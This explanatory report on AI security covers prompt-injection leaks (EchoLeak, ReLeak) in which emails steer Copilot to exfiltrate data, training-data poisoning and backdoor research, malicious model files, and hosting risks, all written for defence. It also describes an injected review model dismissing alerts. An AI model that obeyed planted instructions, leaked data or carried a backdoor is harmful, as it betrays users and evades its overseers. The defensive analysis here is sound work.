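The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business but contained instructions for Copilot. The employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search could pick up the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and placed sensitive information in a web address in its reply. The employee's software contacted that address automatically, which delivered the information to the attacker. Researchers call this a zero-click attack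 because the victim does nothing except use the product normally.

Microsoft had several defences in place, but each one failed. A classifier that detects prompt injection let the email through because it was worded like a message to a person. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's replies did not recognise every form of link. A list of approved sites blocked the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft service that would forward the request to it.

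Copilot never exceeded the employee's permissions, but the attacker obtained whatever the employee could have asked for, without an account. Ravia wrote in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) that, as far as the researchers knew, no administrator's setting or user's behaviour could have prevented the attack. Customers depended entirely on Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and announced it on 11 June.

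Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). An organisation that copied either score into its risk records would still have to consider what its employees' accounts could access.

Similar leaks appeared after the fix. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes a 2026 flaw that required the victim to click a link. On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks under the name ReLeak. One sent data out through Microsoft's search engine Bing, one through documents that Copilot generates, and one through the isolated area where it runs code. Infosecurity Magazine's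 *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives patch dates between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

Willison observed in 2025 that suppliers almost always fix such leaks by blocking the route by which data leaves the system. This is a sensible emergency measure because it quickly stops the known attack. But ReLeak shows why it is hard to rely on. The assistant still reads outsiders' emails alongside private files, and a new feature can add another route out.

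### Why access limits matter more than filters

Prompt injection has much the same cause as SQL injection, but David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison misleads people about how to prevent prompt injection. A programmer can send a database its commands separately from a visitor's text, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

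Developers make indirect prompt injection harder by training models to give the owner's instructions priority, marking outside text as data, and screening inputs for likely attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested how well 13 models from late 2025 resisted these attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply.

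Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, so an owner can't assume that an upgrade will solve the problem. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and against several families of models.

An attacker can try repeatedly, even if each attempt has only a 0.5% chance of success. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not, an attacker who sent 500 emails would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

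The competition's results probably overstate the danger in one respect. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to cause, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adapt over several turns, and developers have released newer models since then.

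Published results for filters need similar caution. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past several with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Willison is suspicious of claims that a product catches 95% of attacks, since an attacker can succeed with just one of the remaining 5%.

Ravia draws the opposite lesson from EchoLeak and recommends filters that look for instructions in outside text to retrieve internal data. Ravia's company sells such products, but the recommendation has some merit. An assistant that could read no private records would be safe from leaks but of little use, so some access has to remain, and it needs protection. A filter can also warn the owner of an attempted attack. But it reduces only the likelihood of a leak, and nobody can reliably measure by how much against future attacks. Limiting access also reduces the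 severity. If the assistant can fetch only one customer's records, a successful attack on System B exposes only those records, however the attack is worded.

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For the plumber's invoice, the application could send the model just the invoice, with no customer records, and accept only an amount and a date in return. Ordinary code would check that these were a number and a date before using them. A dishonest plumber could still state a false amount but could not obtain the customer's medical details. However, customers could no longer ask the assistant open-ended questions about the invoice.

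The NCSC's position has changed little since August 2023, when Martin R wrote in *Thinking about the security of AI systems* that no failsafe measure would remove the risk. David C adds that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. For System B, the insurer might let the assistant discuss claims but have it send questions about medical records to a person.

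### DeepSeek's open database

Many leaks of stored conversations involve no trickery. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Within minutes they found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, in plain text. Visitors had full control of the database, so they could also have altered the entries. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database.

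EchoLeak and the DeepSeek exposure both put private text within a stranger's reach, but they had very different causes:

| | EchoLeak | DeepSeek's database |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model followed instructions in an outsider's email | The database had no password and was open to the internet |
| Skill needed | Specialists had to get past several defences | Basic scanning and a web browser |
| Data within reach | What one employee could open | Logs from many users |
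| Who could prevent it | Microsoft | DeepSeek, with ordinary access controls |
| Effect of the fix | Closed one way out | Ended the exposure |

The second cause seems far more common. The security firm Crissy Field examined apps built with the AI coding service Lovable. Of 34,545 apps that used one popular database service, 24,664 (71%) returned records to a visitor who had not logged in. Some of those records may have been meant for the public, but Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that email addresses were readable on 7,403 sites. The researchers blamed missing rules about which database rows each user may see.

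In another example, which came to light in January 2026, a configuration mistake in the app Chat & Ask AI exposed hundreds of millions of private messages, some of them about suicide, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*.

The insurer should therefore deal with misconfiguration first. It can scan its own systems from outside every day to find out for certain whether a database is open, but no scan can give that certainty about prompt injection.

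However, the lack of known victims of prompt injection is weaker evidence than it looks, because the resulting leaks can be hard to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's research tool that let an attacker extract data from a user's inbox by sending a malicious email. The data left from the supplier's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and network might have found no trace of the leak.

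### Logs, retention and reviewers

DeepSeek's exposed database was mostly a log, and system owners have good reasons to keep logs. The NCSC wants owners to log enough data to investigate a compromise that nobody noticed at the time, and to keep records of flagged behaviour for audit and review them regularly. David C suggests that owners consider logging full inputs and outputs, as well as every call to another program. Failed calls are especially useful because an attacker will probably have to practise, and the failures may show up before the attack works.

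But monitoring creates a log, which is a second store of sensitive data. System B's search software keeps each customer's records separate, while the log holds text from all customers' records in one place, where the software's checks don't apply. At 2,000 conversations a day, the log would exceed the 40,000 conversations in the fine-tuning data within three weeks.

An investigator might need a log that goes back several months. Microsoft learned of the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and announced it in June, so a company checking whether anyone had used the flaw in the meantime would have needed about five months of records. If System B kept its log for a year to be safe, the log would contain 730,000 conversations.

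The insurer can reduce this by setting different retention periods for different parts of the log. It might keep the full text for 30 days, so a thief would get 60,000 conversations. It could keep a shorter record of each event for 12 months, listing the time, the account, the reference numbers of the records fetched, the programs called and the names of any outside sites contacted. This record should leave out the rest of each web address, which may contain stolen data, as in EchoLeak. The insurer would keep flagged conversations until a named manager closed the investigation.

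With this arrangement, an investigator who learned of a flaw five months late could see which records the assistant had fetched, but usually not the text that led it to fetch them. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a log that would contain medical and bank details. The limit also has to cover backups, because if the insurer keeps them for 90 days, text deleted from the log after 30 days can survive for 120.

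The application should remove keys and passwords before writing a log entry, because anyone who stole the log could use them to enter other systems. It can also replace names and policy numbers with codes and store the list of codes separately, which the NCSC calls pseudonymisation. Someone casually browsing the log would then learn less, but the conversations would not be anonymous.

Reviewers need different amounts of detail. The NCSC recommends matching what people see to their role, and requires proper procedures when human reviewers handle personal data. An engineer investigating slow replies needs times and error codes but not the conversations. Staff who check a sample of replies for mistakes can usually work with coded names. A security reviewer may need to know who a customer is, but a second person should approve the lookup and the system should record it. Reviewers should not be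 able to edit this record, because an insider who looks up a neighbour's claim has a reason to delete the entry.

If the insurer uses a language model to help review the log, the model will read both attackers' messages and every customer's private details. That meets two of Willison's three conditions, so the insurer should give the model no way to communicate externally. A person should also decide whether to close an alert, because an attacker's message could persuade the model to dismiss it.

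## Checking who can alter the training data and the model

An attacker who edits a record in System B's retrieval store can mislead customers only until somebody corrects the record. Tampering with training data does more lasting damage, because correcting the data does not change a model that has already learned from it. The analyst therefore lists everything that shapes each model and asks who can write to it, how much they could change and whether anyone would notice. For the insurer, the answers might look like this:

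| Source | Who can write to it | How much they could change | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text behind System B's original model | Anyone with a website | A tiny share, but possibly hundreds of pages | Very unlikely, since the insurer never sees this text |
| Purchased data | The seller, its suppliers and their staff | All of it | Only if the insurer has records to compare it with |
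| Labels | Fraud investigators and customer service staff | Their own cases | If a second person checks a sample |
| New claims | Claimants | Their own claims, or hundreds for a fraud ring | Only if somebody investigates |
| User feedback | Any customer | As many ratings as the website accepts | If the insurer compares accounts |
| Pre-trained model | Its developer, or an intruder at the developer | Every weight | A later change, yes; an original flaw, probably not |
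| Model files and libraries | Their maintainers, or a thief with a maintainer's password | Anything on the computer that loads them | Sometimes |

### How a backdoor gets in

Suppose a contractor who helps prepare System B's fine-tuning data wants the assistant to promise cover to anyone who uses a certain odd phrase. The contractor adds conversations in which a customer uses the phrase and the assistant confirms that the policy will pay. Because the phrase appears nowhere else in the data, no other example trains the model against this response, and the model can learn to link the phrase with a promise of cover without changing its answers to ordinary questions.

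This is also why a backdoor can work with so little data. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to outweigh the clean training examples, but one who plants a backdoor has almost none to outweigh.

### How much data an attacker needs

Early research usually assumed that attackers controlled much more of the data. Grosse and colleagues surveyed practitioners about outsiders' access and compared the answers with published attacks. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning that reduces general performance, the attacks altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacks altered 10% to 30%. That might mean a few hundred files for a small image classifier. For a language model that learns from 260 billion tokens, 10% would be more than 15 million documents of 1,700 tokens each, which hardly any attacker could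 supply.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more text, as developers normally do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

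The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models. The attack failed with 100 documents. In fine-tuning, too, a given number of poisoned examples remained about as effective when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

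The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and included the later training. The researchers poisoned only the initial web text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents. The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. Poisoned and clean models scored nearly the same on standard tests, so ordinary testing would not have revealed it. But in a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent took the harmful action on just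 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The effect was much weaker than in the gibberish experiment, which used only 250 documents. An analyst should therefore treat the 250 figure as evidence that percentages are a poor measure of safety, not as the number of documents that would compromise any model.

Several weak attacks can also combine into an effective one. Developers often follow fine-tuning with preference training, which uses pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. The two datasets may come from different suppliers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. After they poisoned 90 of 24,500 fine-tuning examples, the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time, but clean preference training then reduced that rate to almost zero. With one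 common training method, poisoned preference data also had little effect by itself. The backdoor worked when the researchers poisoned both datasets, so an owner who tested each supplier's data separately would have judged both harmless.

Clean training disabled the backdoor in this experiment but not in the one by Hu and colleagues, perhaps because the planted behaviours differed. Preference training that rewards harmless answers directly opposes a backdoor that produces harmful ones, but it may not affect an unrelated action that the model learned much earlier. Whatever the reason, an owner can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor.

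### Public and purchased data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to get poisoned examples into a large dataset, which researchers had for years assumed attackers could do, without showing how. One uses expired domain names. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them, so anyone can buy the domain and put a different image at the old address. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues altered 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, and the model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

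The second way used Wikipedia, whose editors usually undo vandalism quickly. But many developers train on copies that Wikipedia publishes on a predictable schedule, and a false edit made just before an article is copied stays in the copy even if an editor removes it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles this way. The estimate doesn't account for limits such as blocks on suspicious accounts.

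A search for signs that anyone had bought expired domain names to poison two of the datasets found none. The maintainers of six datasets have since added hashes of the images, so the $60 price is now mainly of historical interest. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the agency responsible for Australia's cyber security, cites research in which about 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. That figure is hard to interpret because the agency also says that poisoning is difficult to detect. Some of those organisations may have mistaken ordinary bad data for poisoning, and others may have been poisoned without knowing it.

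The insurer can ask the developer of System B's original model where the training data came from and when it was collected, and prefer a developer that answers. The insurer should ask sellers of purchased data the same questions, since they may have collected it from public websites. A contract can require answers and notice of changes, but the insurer should still compare a sample of the data with records it trusts.

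### Labellers and other insiders

An insider can poison a model by mislabelling its training data, without changing any code. For example, a fraud investigator who marks a friend's false claims as honest gets those claims paid and also trains System A to classify similar claims as honest. The NCSC recommends vetting labellers according to how much harm a wrong label could do. Where vetting is impractical, it suggests splitting the dataset so that no labeller has access to all of it.

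Splitting data preparation among several people works well against general damage but less well against backdoors. If ten people each prepared 4,000 of System B's 40,000 conversations, one of them could still add the 90 bad examples that were enough to create a backdoor in the fine-tuning experiment. Those examples would make up about 2% of that person's work.

Checking a random sample is a better defence. If a second person reviewed 5% of the conversations, the sample would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95⁹⁰) of including at least one of the 90. The reviewer would still have to recognise the error. An obviously false promise of cover would probably stand out, but a slightly generous reading of a policy might not. The insurer should choose the sample after the labelling is finished and not tell the labellers which items are in it. It should also investigate errors that share a phrase or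 a customer, because honest mistakes are usually more scattered.

### Continual learning

The NCSC uses the term "continual learning" for any case in which data collected during operation affects the model's behaviour. By that definition, System A learns continually even if the insurer retrains it only four times a year. Claimants can write to its training data at any time.

In the earlier example, fraudsters found a wording that got 30 extra false claims a week past System A. Over 13 weeks that makes 390 claims, which would enter the next training set labelled as honest. They would be only 0.02% of just over 2 million claims, but almost every claim with that wording would have the same wrong label. The next version could become more confident that the wording is safe, even though the fraudsters had no plan to poison the training data.

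Attackers could also alter the model through user feedback. If the insurer trained System B to prefer replies that customers marked as helpful, a group with many accounts could train it to give wrong answers about cover by marking those answers as helpful. The insurer could limit how many ratings count from each customer and exclude ratings from new accounts, although this would also discard some honest ratings.

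Refusing to retrain would also carry risks because, according to the NCSC, continual learning helps a model keep up with changes in the world and gives attackers a moving target. The NCSC recommends testing each retrained model as thoroughly as the first release. The insurer could keep new claims out of the training data until it has investigated a random sample of them, then compare the new version with the previous one on claims whose outcomes it has verified. If the results differed greatly, a person would have to approve the new version before release. The insurer should also compare the new version with the original, because an attacker might change the model a little each time it is retrained.

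### Files that run code

Loading a downloaded model can run an attacker's code on the computer, even if the model's weights are harmless. Many model files use Pickle, a format for saving objects in the programming language Python. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and the computer carries them out while loading the file. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or open a connection to another machine. These instructions run with the permissions of the person who loaded the file, so at the insurer they might reach the claims database.

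The Australian Signals Directorate recommends formats that store only weights and cannot contain code, and it considers their drawbacks small. Using these formats wherever possible is sensible, but Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* why they don't fully solve the problem. The user must still get the code that describes the model's architecture separately. Flaws in the loading software can also make a supposedly safe format dangerous. Researchers disclosed such a flaw in Keras, a widely used machine-learning library, in early 2025.

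Most scanners examine a file without running it and look for patterns seen in earlier attacks. They are quick but can miss new methods. Weeks after the Keras flaw was disclosed, some scanners on the model-sharing site Hugging Face still did not flag files that exploited it.

Digregorio and colleagues instead run the model and watch what it does to the computer. Their tool, RE-MOAT, treats loading and inference separately, because a model legitimately does different things in each phase. They first ran about 1,600 models and recorded actions such as opening files, starting programs and connecting to the internet. After checking these actions by hand, they made a short list of permitted ones for each phase and library. RE-MOAT raises an alarm at any other action. For example, a model should not need to contact a remote server while loading from a local disk. Models that use the same library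 behave very similarly, which makes such a list easier to write than it would be for software in general.

The researchers ran RE-MOAT on 77,974 files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, or about one in 3,400, and manual checks confirmed that all 23 were malicious. They also compared it with five existing tools on a smaller collection:

| Tool and method | Harmless files flagged or blocked (of 275) | Malicious files missed (of 59) | Missed under earlier researchers' labels (of 80) |
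|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan: matches known patterns | 35 | 5 | 7 |
| ModelTracer: watches for a fixed set of actions | 1 | 17 | 38 |
| PickleBall: restricts loading for each model | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode: restricts loading | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling: permits only known-safe components | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| RE-MOAT: permits only expected actions | 0 | 0 | 21 |

The last two columns differ because the researchers reclassified 21 files as harmless. Most of these only printed a message, so the decision seems reasonable, but RE-MOAT's perfect score depends on it. In the larger test, they checked only flagged files by hand, so nobody knows how many malicious ones RE-MOAT missed. That test also covered only loading the files, and left out about 10,800 that needed extra software. A malicious file might also detect that it is being monitored and not carry out its attack, although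 the researchers knew of no model file that does this.

The insurer could prefer weights-only files, scan them, and load each new model first on an isolated computer with no passwords or customer data. None of these checks would find a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored model does nothing unusual to the computer.

Libraries need the same care as model files. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining software without knowing it. Attackers also publish malicious libraries under names that resemble popular ones. The insurer should install only approved versions from its own store, and test each update before adding it.

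### Hashes, signatures and rollback

If System B's developer publishes a hash of the original weights file, the insurer can use it to detect whether an intruder later replaced the file. The insurer should get the hash from a different place than the file, because an intruder who controls the download page could replace both. A digital signature adds evidence of who released the file, as long as nobody has stolen the signing key. Neither the hash nor the signature can reveal poisoning that happened before the developer published the file.

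Hash checks can also reject files that have changed harmlessly. Carlini and colleagues compared the images in a dataset from 2018 with those at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many websites had probably just resized or compressed their images. A strict check would have discarded 1.8 million images to keep out possibly a handful of malicious ones. An organisation that stores its own copy of a dataset avoids this problem, but it must pay for storage and needs the right to keep the data.

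Provenance records show where each item of data came from and who changed it. The NCSC recommends version control for datasets and models, with a record of every change, review before a change takes effect, and a way to return to an earlier version. The insurer could use these records to find every label a dishonest investigator had entered, when it might otherwise have to distrust the whole dataset.

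Rollback works only if the owner still has a clean version and can tell which one it is. A backdoor may go unused for a year, so keeping only the last two versions could leave the insurer with nothing safe to restore. Old datasets contain conversations that customers have since asked to have erased, so the insurer would have to repeat those deletions before retraining.

### Poison detection

Some tools try to find poisoned examples in a dataset before training. The NCSC recommends them only as a last resort, when an owner cannot get more trusted data, because researchers have tested them mainly in academic settings.

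*SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning training data, supports this caution. It cites a test of five ways to pick out clean examples from a standard image dataset. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Other methods compare the data with examples the owner has already verified. They need between 100 verified examples and 20% of the dataset. For System B, 20% would mean checking 8,000 conversations by hand.

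One explanation for the failures, given in *TraceGuard* (2026), is that many filters judge each example separately, while a poisoning attack depends on the combined effect of examples that may each look normal. Examining many examples together should help but may not be enough. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive defences applied to the data. Its tests included filters that examined many samples at once and defenders who knew the attack's method and target.

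A filter also has to be almost perfect if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. A filter that removed 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would leave 250. If it also wrongly removed 5% of System B's conversations, the insurer would lose 2,000 conversations, probably including many with its most unusual customers.

The insurer cannot use even this last resort for the web text that System B's original model was trained on, because it doesn't have the data. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them, since a backdoor causes harm only when the model acts on it. The limit on which records System B's search software can fetch would still hold if somebody had poisoned the model.

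## Comparing cloud, on-premises and on-device hosting

Software limits which records System B can fetch, and whoever controls the computer running that software can switch the limit off. Where a model runs therefore determines whom the owner has to trust. An organisation can call a supplier's model over the internet, or it can run its own model on computers rented in a public cloud, on its own servers (on-premises hosting), or on users' phones and laptops.

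| | Supplier's model | Own model in a public cloud | Own servers | Users' devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the data | The supplier and any company that hosts it | The owner's staff and, without special hardware, the cloud provider | The owner's staff | The user |
| Who can take the weights | The supplier's staff, or an intruder there | The owner's staff, the provider's administrators, or a neighbour who breaks out of a shared machine | The owner's staff, or anyone who gets into the building or network | Every user |
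| Who patches | The supplier, except for the customer's own application | The provider for the hardware, the owner for most of the rest | The owner | The owner issues updates and users install them |
| Whom the law can compel | The supplier and the customer | The provider and the owner | The owner | The user, and the owner for any data sent back |
| What probably fails most often | Stolen access keys, conversations kept too long | Open storage, excessive permissions | Late patches, forgotten services | Copied models, old versions still in use |

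The last row is a judgement based on published incidents, which are an uneven sample. Many systems also combine several hosting arrangements. If System B sent foreign-language questions to a supplier for translation, the insurer would have to assess the supplier as well as the cloud.

### Shared responsibility

Cloud providers and their customers divide the security work, an arrangement called shared responsibility. In Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the division depends on how much the customer rents. A customer that rents only infrastructure maintains the operating system and everything that runs on it. If it rents a platform, the provider maintains the operating system, and the customer is responsible for its own code, configuration and access controls. If it rents finished software, the provider manages the whole application. The customer is always responsible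 for its data and for deciding who may use the service.

Microsoft also divides AI systems into three layers. The platform runs the model, the application assembles each prompt and connects the model to other data, and the usage layer covers what people do with the system. A supplier's safety filters usually work at the platform layer, so they can't correct a mistake in the application, such as a search that returns another customer's records.

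System B runs on rented infrastructure, so the insurer has to patch its inference server, the program that loads the model and answers requests. If the insurer called a supplier's model instead, the supplier would patch the server, but the insurer would still have to write and test the filter on customer records.

Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products and build custom models only if they have deep expertise. It sells such products, but the advice is reasonable for a company with nobody to install patches. However, customers cannot fix flaws in these products themselves, as Copilot's users found with the EchoLeak vulnerability.

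### Isolation between tenants

Cloud providers save money by running programs from several customers, or tenants, on the same hardware. They often separate these programs with containers, which package a program with the files it needs but share the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own operating system.

This separation may be especially likely to fail in AI services. According to a 2024 SC Media report on flaws in SAP's AI service, researchers at Wiz had already found similar problems at Hugging Face and Replicate. They explained that letting customers upload models to these services amounts to letting them run any code they like.

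Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, published in July 2025, describes another flaw, this time in the software that gives containers access to Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. A helper program with full control of the host prepared each container and accepted some settings from it, which a customer could use to make the helper run their own code. On a shared machine, that customer could then read or alter every other tenant's data and models. The attack needed only three lines of configuration, and the flaw had a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Nvidia released a fix, but Wiz recommends never relying on containers alone to separate tenants.

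A flaw in Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service for training and running models, let an attacker reach a victim's model without sharing a machine with it. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* explains that Google's software library copied a customer's model to a storage area called a bucket. If the customer had not chosen a bucket, the library generated a predictable bucket name from the project name and region. An attacker could create a bucket with that name first. The library checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it copied the model into the attacker's bucket.

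In a test by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group, the attacker's program replaced the model 1.4 seconds after the upload. Google's service read the replacement about a second later. Hidden code in the file then sent out the service's credentials, which also gave access to models from the victim's other deployments. The attack worked only if the victim had never used the default bucket in that region.

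Google finished fixing the Vertex AI flaw on 15 April 2026, but the faulty code was in a library that customers install themselves, so customers who assumed Google had dealt with the problem could still be exposed. The Hacker News (2026) advised customers to check the library's version in every notebook and training pipeline as well as on live services. The flaw was the second of its kind in Vertex AI that year.

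### Whether on-premises hosting is safer

An organisation that uses its own servers doesn't share hardware with other customers or have to trust a cloud provider's administrators. But it has to do all the work that a provider would otherwise do, and whether it ends up safer depends on how well it does that work. The best evidence on this comes from a year-long study of Ollama.

Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, has no built-in check on who sends requests. The ordinary installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but the official container version accepts them from any network. Many tutorials also tell users to allow requests from other machines. Without a firewall, anyone on the internet can then use the model, delete it or install another.

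In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such servers by scanning all public IPv4 addresses daily from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026. IPv4 is the older and still very common system of internet addresses. They tried Ollama's default network port at each address. When a server gave the expected answer, they asked for its version and list of models but never sent it a prompt. They collected data on 362 days, 11 of which had unusually low coverage.

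The number of exposed servers rose from 10,473 on the first day to a peak of 16,821 in late April. It fell to about 11,500 in July, then climbed to 16,059 by the last day, 53% above the starting level. Over the year, 152,137 different addresses appeared.

About 6% of the addresses changed from one day to the next. Just over a quarter appeared on only one day, and the median address appeared on five, but 10.3% appeared on at least 90. These long-lived addresses must account for at least 29% of the 4.8 million daily observations, so on a typical day a substantial share of the exposed servers had been, or would be, open for months. The study also counted addresses rather than servers, so if an internet provider gave a home computer a new address every week, one long exposure would be counted as many short ones.

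Few owners installed updates. Xu and colleagues picked five security fixes and tracked the addresses running older versions. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded, depending on the fix, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared from the scan. At most about 8% of the addresses still responding had upgraded. Owners may have done somewhat better than this, because a server put behind a firewall would also have disappeared from the scan.

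Overall figures can make patching seem more common than it is. After one fix came out, the share of servers running older versions fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because old servers went offline and new ones arrived with newer software. A version from 2024 was still the most common over the whole year.

The study is a limited test of on-premises hosting in the literal sense, because many of the neglected servers were on rented machines. Only 43% of the addresses had a registered name that might indicate who ran them. Of those, 57% belonged to cloud or hosting companies and about 15% to home internet connections. The scan also could not detect well-protected servers, so it gives no estimate of the share of self-hosted models that are exposed.

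The results suggest that running one's own model server is risky when nobody has the job of maintaining it, whether it is in the office or in a cloud data centre. Pillar Security's decoys recorded attackers looking for such servers. Because only staff use System A, the insurer can block all connections to it from the internet, which it can't do for a public assistant.

### Flaws in inference servers

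Organisations that host their own language models often use Ollama, vLLM or SGLang as the inference server. Researchers found serious flaws in all three in 2026.

*Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the security company Cyera, describes a flaw that let a stranger read Ollama's memory with three requests. That memory could contain other users' questions and the replies. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed to the internet, nearly 19 times as many as Xu and colleagues had found on the last day of their scan three months earlier. Xu and colleagues' scan missed servers on other ports and newer types of address, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. A count that added up addresses over several months would be much higher than a one-day count.

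Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* reports that a malformed image could let an attacker take over a vLLM server, and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. A separate flaw, recorded in NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), let a malicious model file run code on servers that used Python's optimised mode, because a security check was written as an assert statement, which that mode skips.

The flaws in SGLang were worse in one respect because no fix was ready. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described six of them on 30 July 2026 after failing to reach an agreement with the project's maintainers. It had published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) in May, when it also got no response.

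| Program | What an attacker could do | Condition | Status when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Read the server's memory | Network access | Fixed in version 0.17.1 |
| vLLM | Run code by sending a malformed image | The server processes images | Fixed in version 0.14.1 |
| vLLM | Run code through a malicious model | The owner loads the model in Python's optimised mode | Fixed in version 0.22.0 |
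| SGLang | Copy all the weights | The owner has set no access keys | No fix |
| SGLang | Read access keys | The owner has set only an administrator key | No fix |

For System B, the insurer should place the inference server on a private network where only the insurer's own application can reach it. The application would check who the customer is and pass on only text. This would block the malformed image and most direct attacks on the server, but not an attack by someone already inside the network. CERT/CC also recommends switching off unused functions.

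### Confidential computing

A cloud provider can encrypt data on its disks and networks, but a processor normally needs the data in readable form to work on it. A dishonest administrator could therefore read prompts or weights from the computer's memory. In confidential computing, the processor protects them by creating an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and encrypting that area's memory with keys that the provider's software never receives.

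The customer also needs evidence that the protection is switched on. The hardware provides it through attestation, which for System B would work like this:

1. The insurer encrypts the fine-tuned weights before uploading them and keeps the key.
2. The cloud provider starts a protected virtual machine. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
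3. The insurer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it approved. A GPU with the same protection supplies its own signed report.
4. If everything matches, the insurer sends the key over an encrypted connection, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

Confidential computing protects the weights and conversations from the provider's administrators and from other customers on the same hardware who break out of their containers. It does not protect against prompt injection or poisoned weights, because the protected machine runs whatever the owner approved. Anyone who can send requests to the inference server can also still exploit a flaw in it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that with Intel's TDX, a widely used version of the technology, the customer has to trust a complete operating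 system inside the protected area.

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured how much protecting a model with trusted hardware slows it down. On Nvidia's H100 GPU, the model produced 4–8% less text per second. On ordinary processors the reduction was usually less than 10%, but it reached 12–24% when the work was split between two processors, partly because they had to encrypt the data passing between them. Cryptographic methods that compute directly on encrypted data need no trusted hardware, but they can be up to 10,000 times slower.

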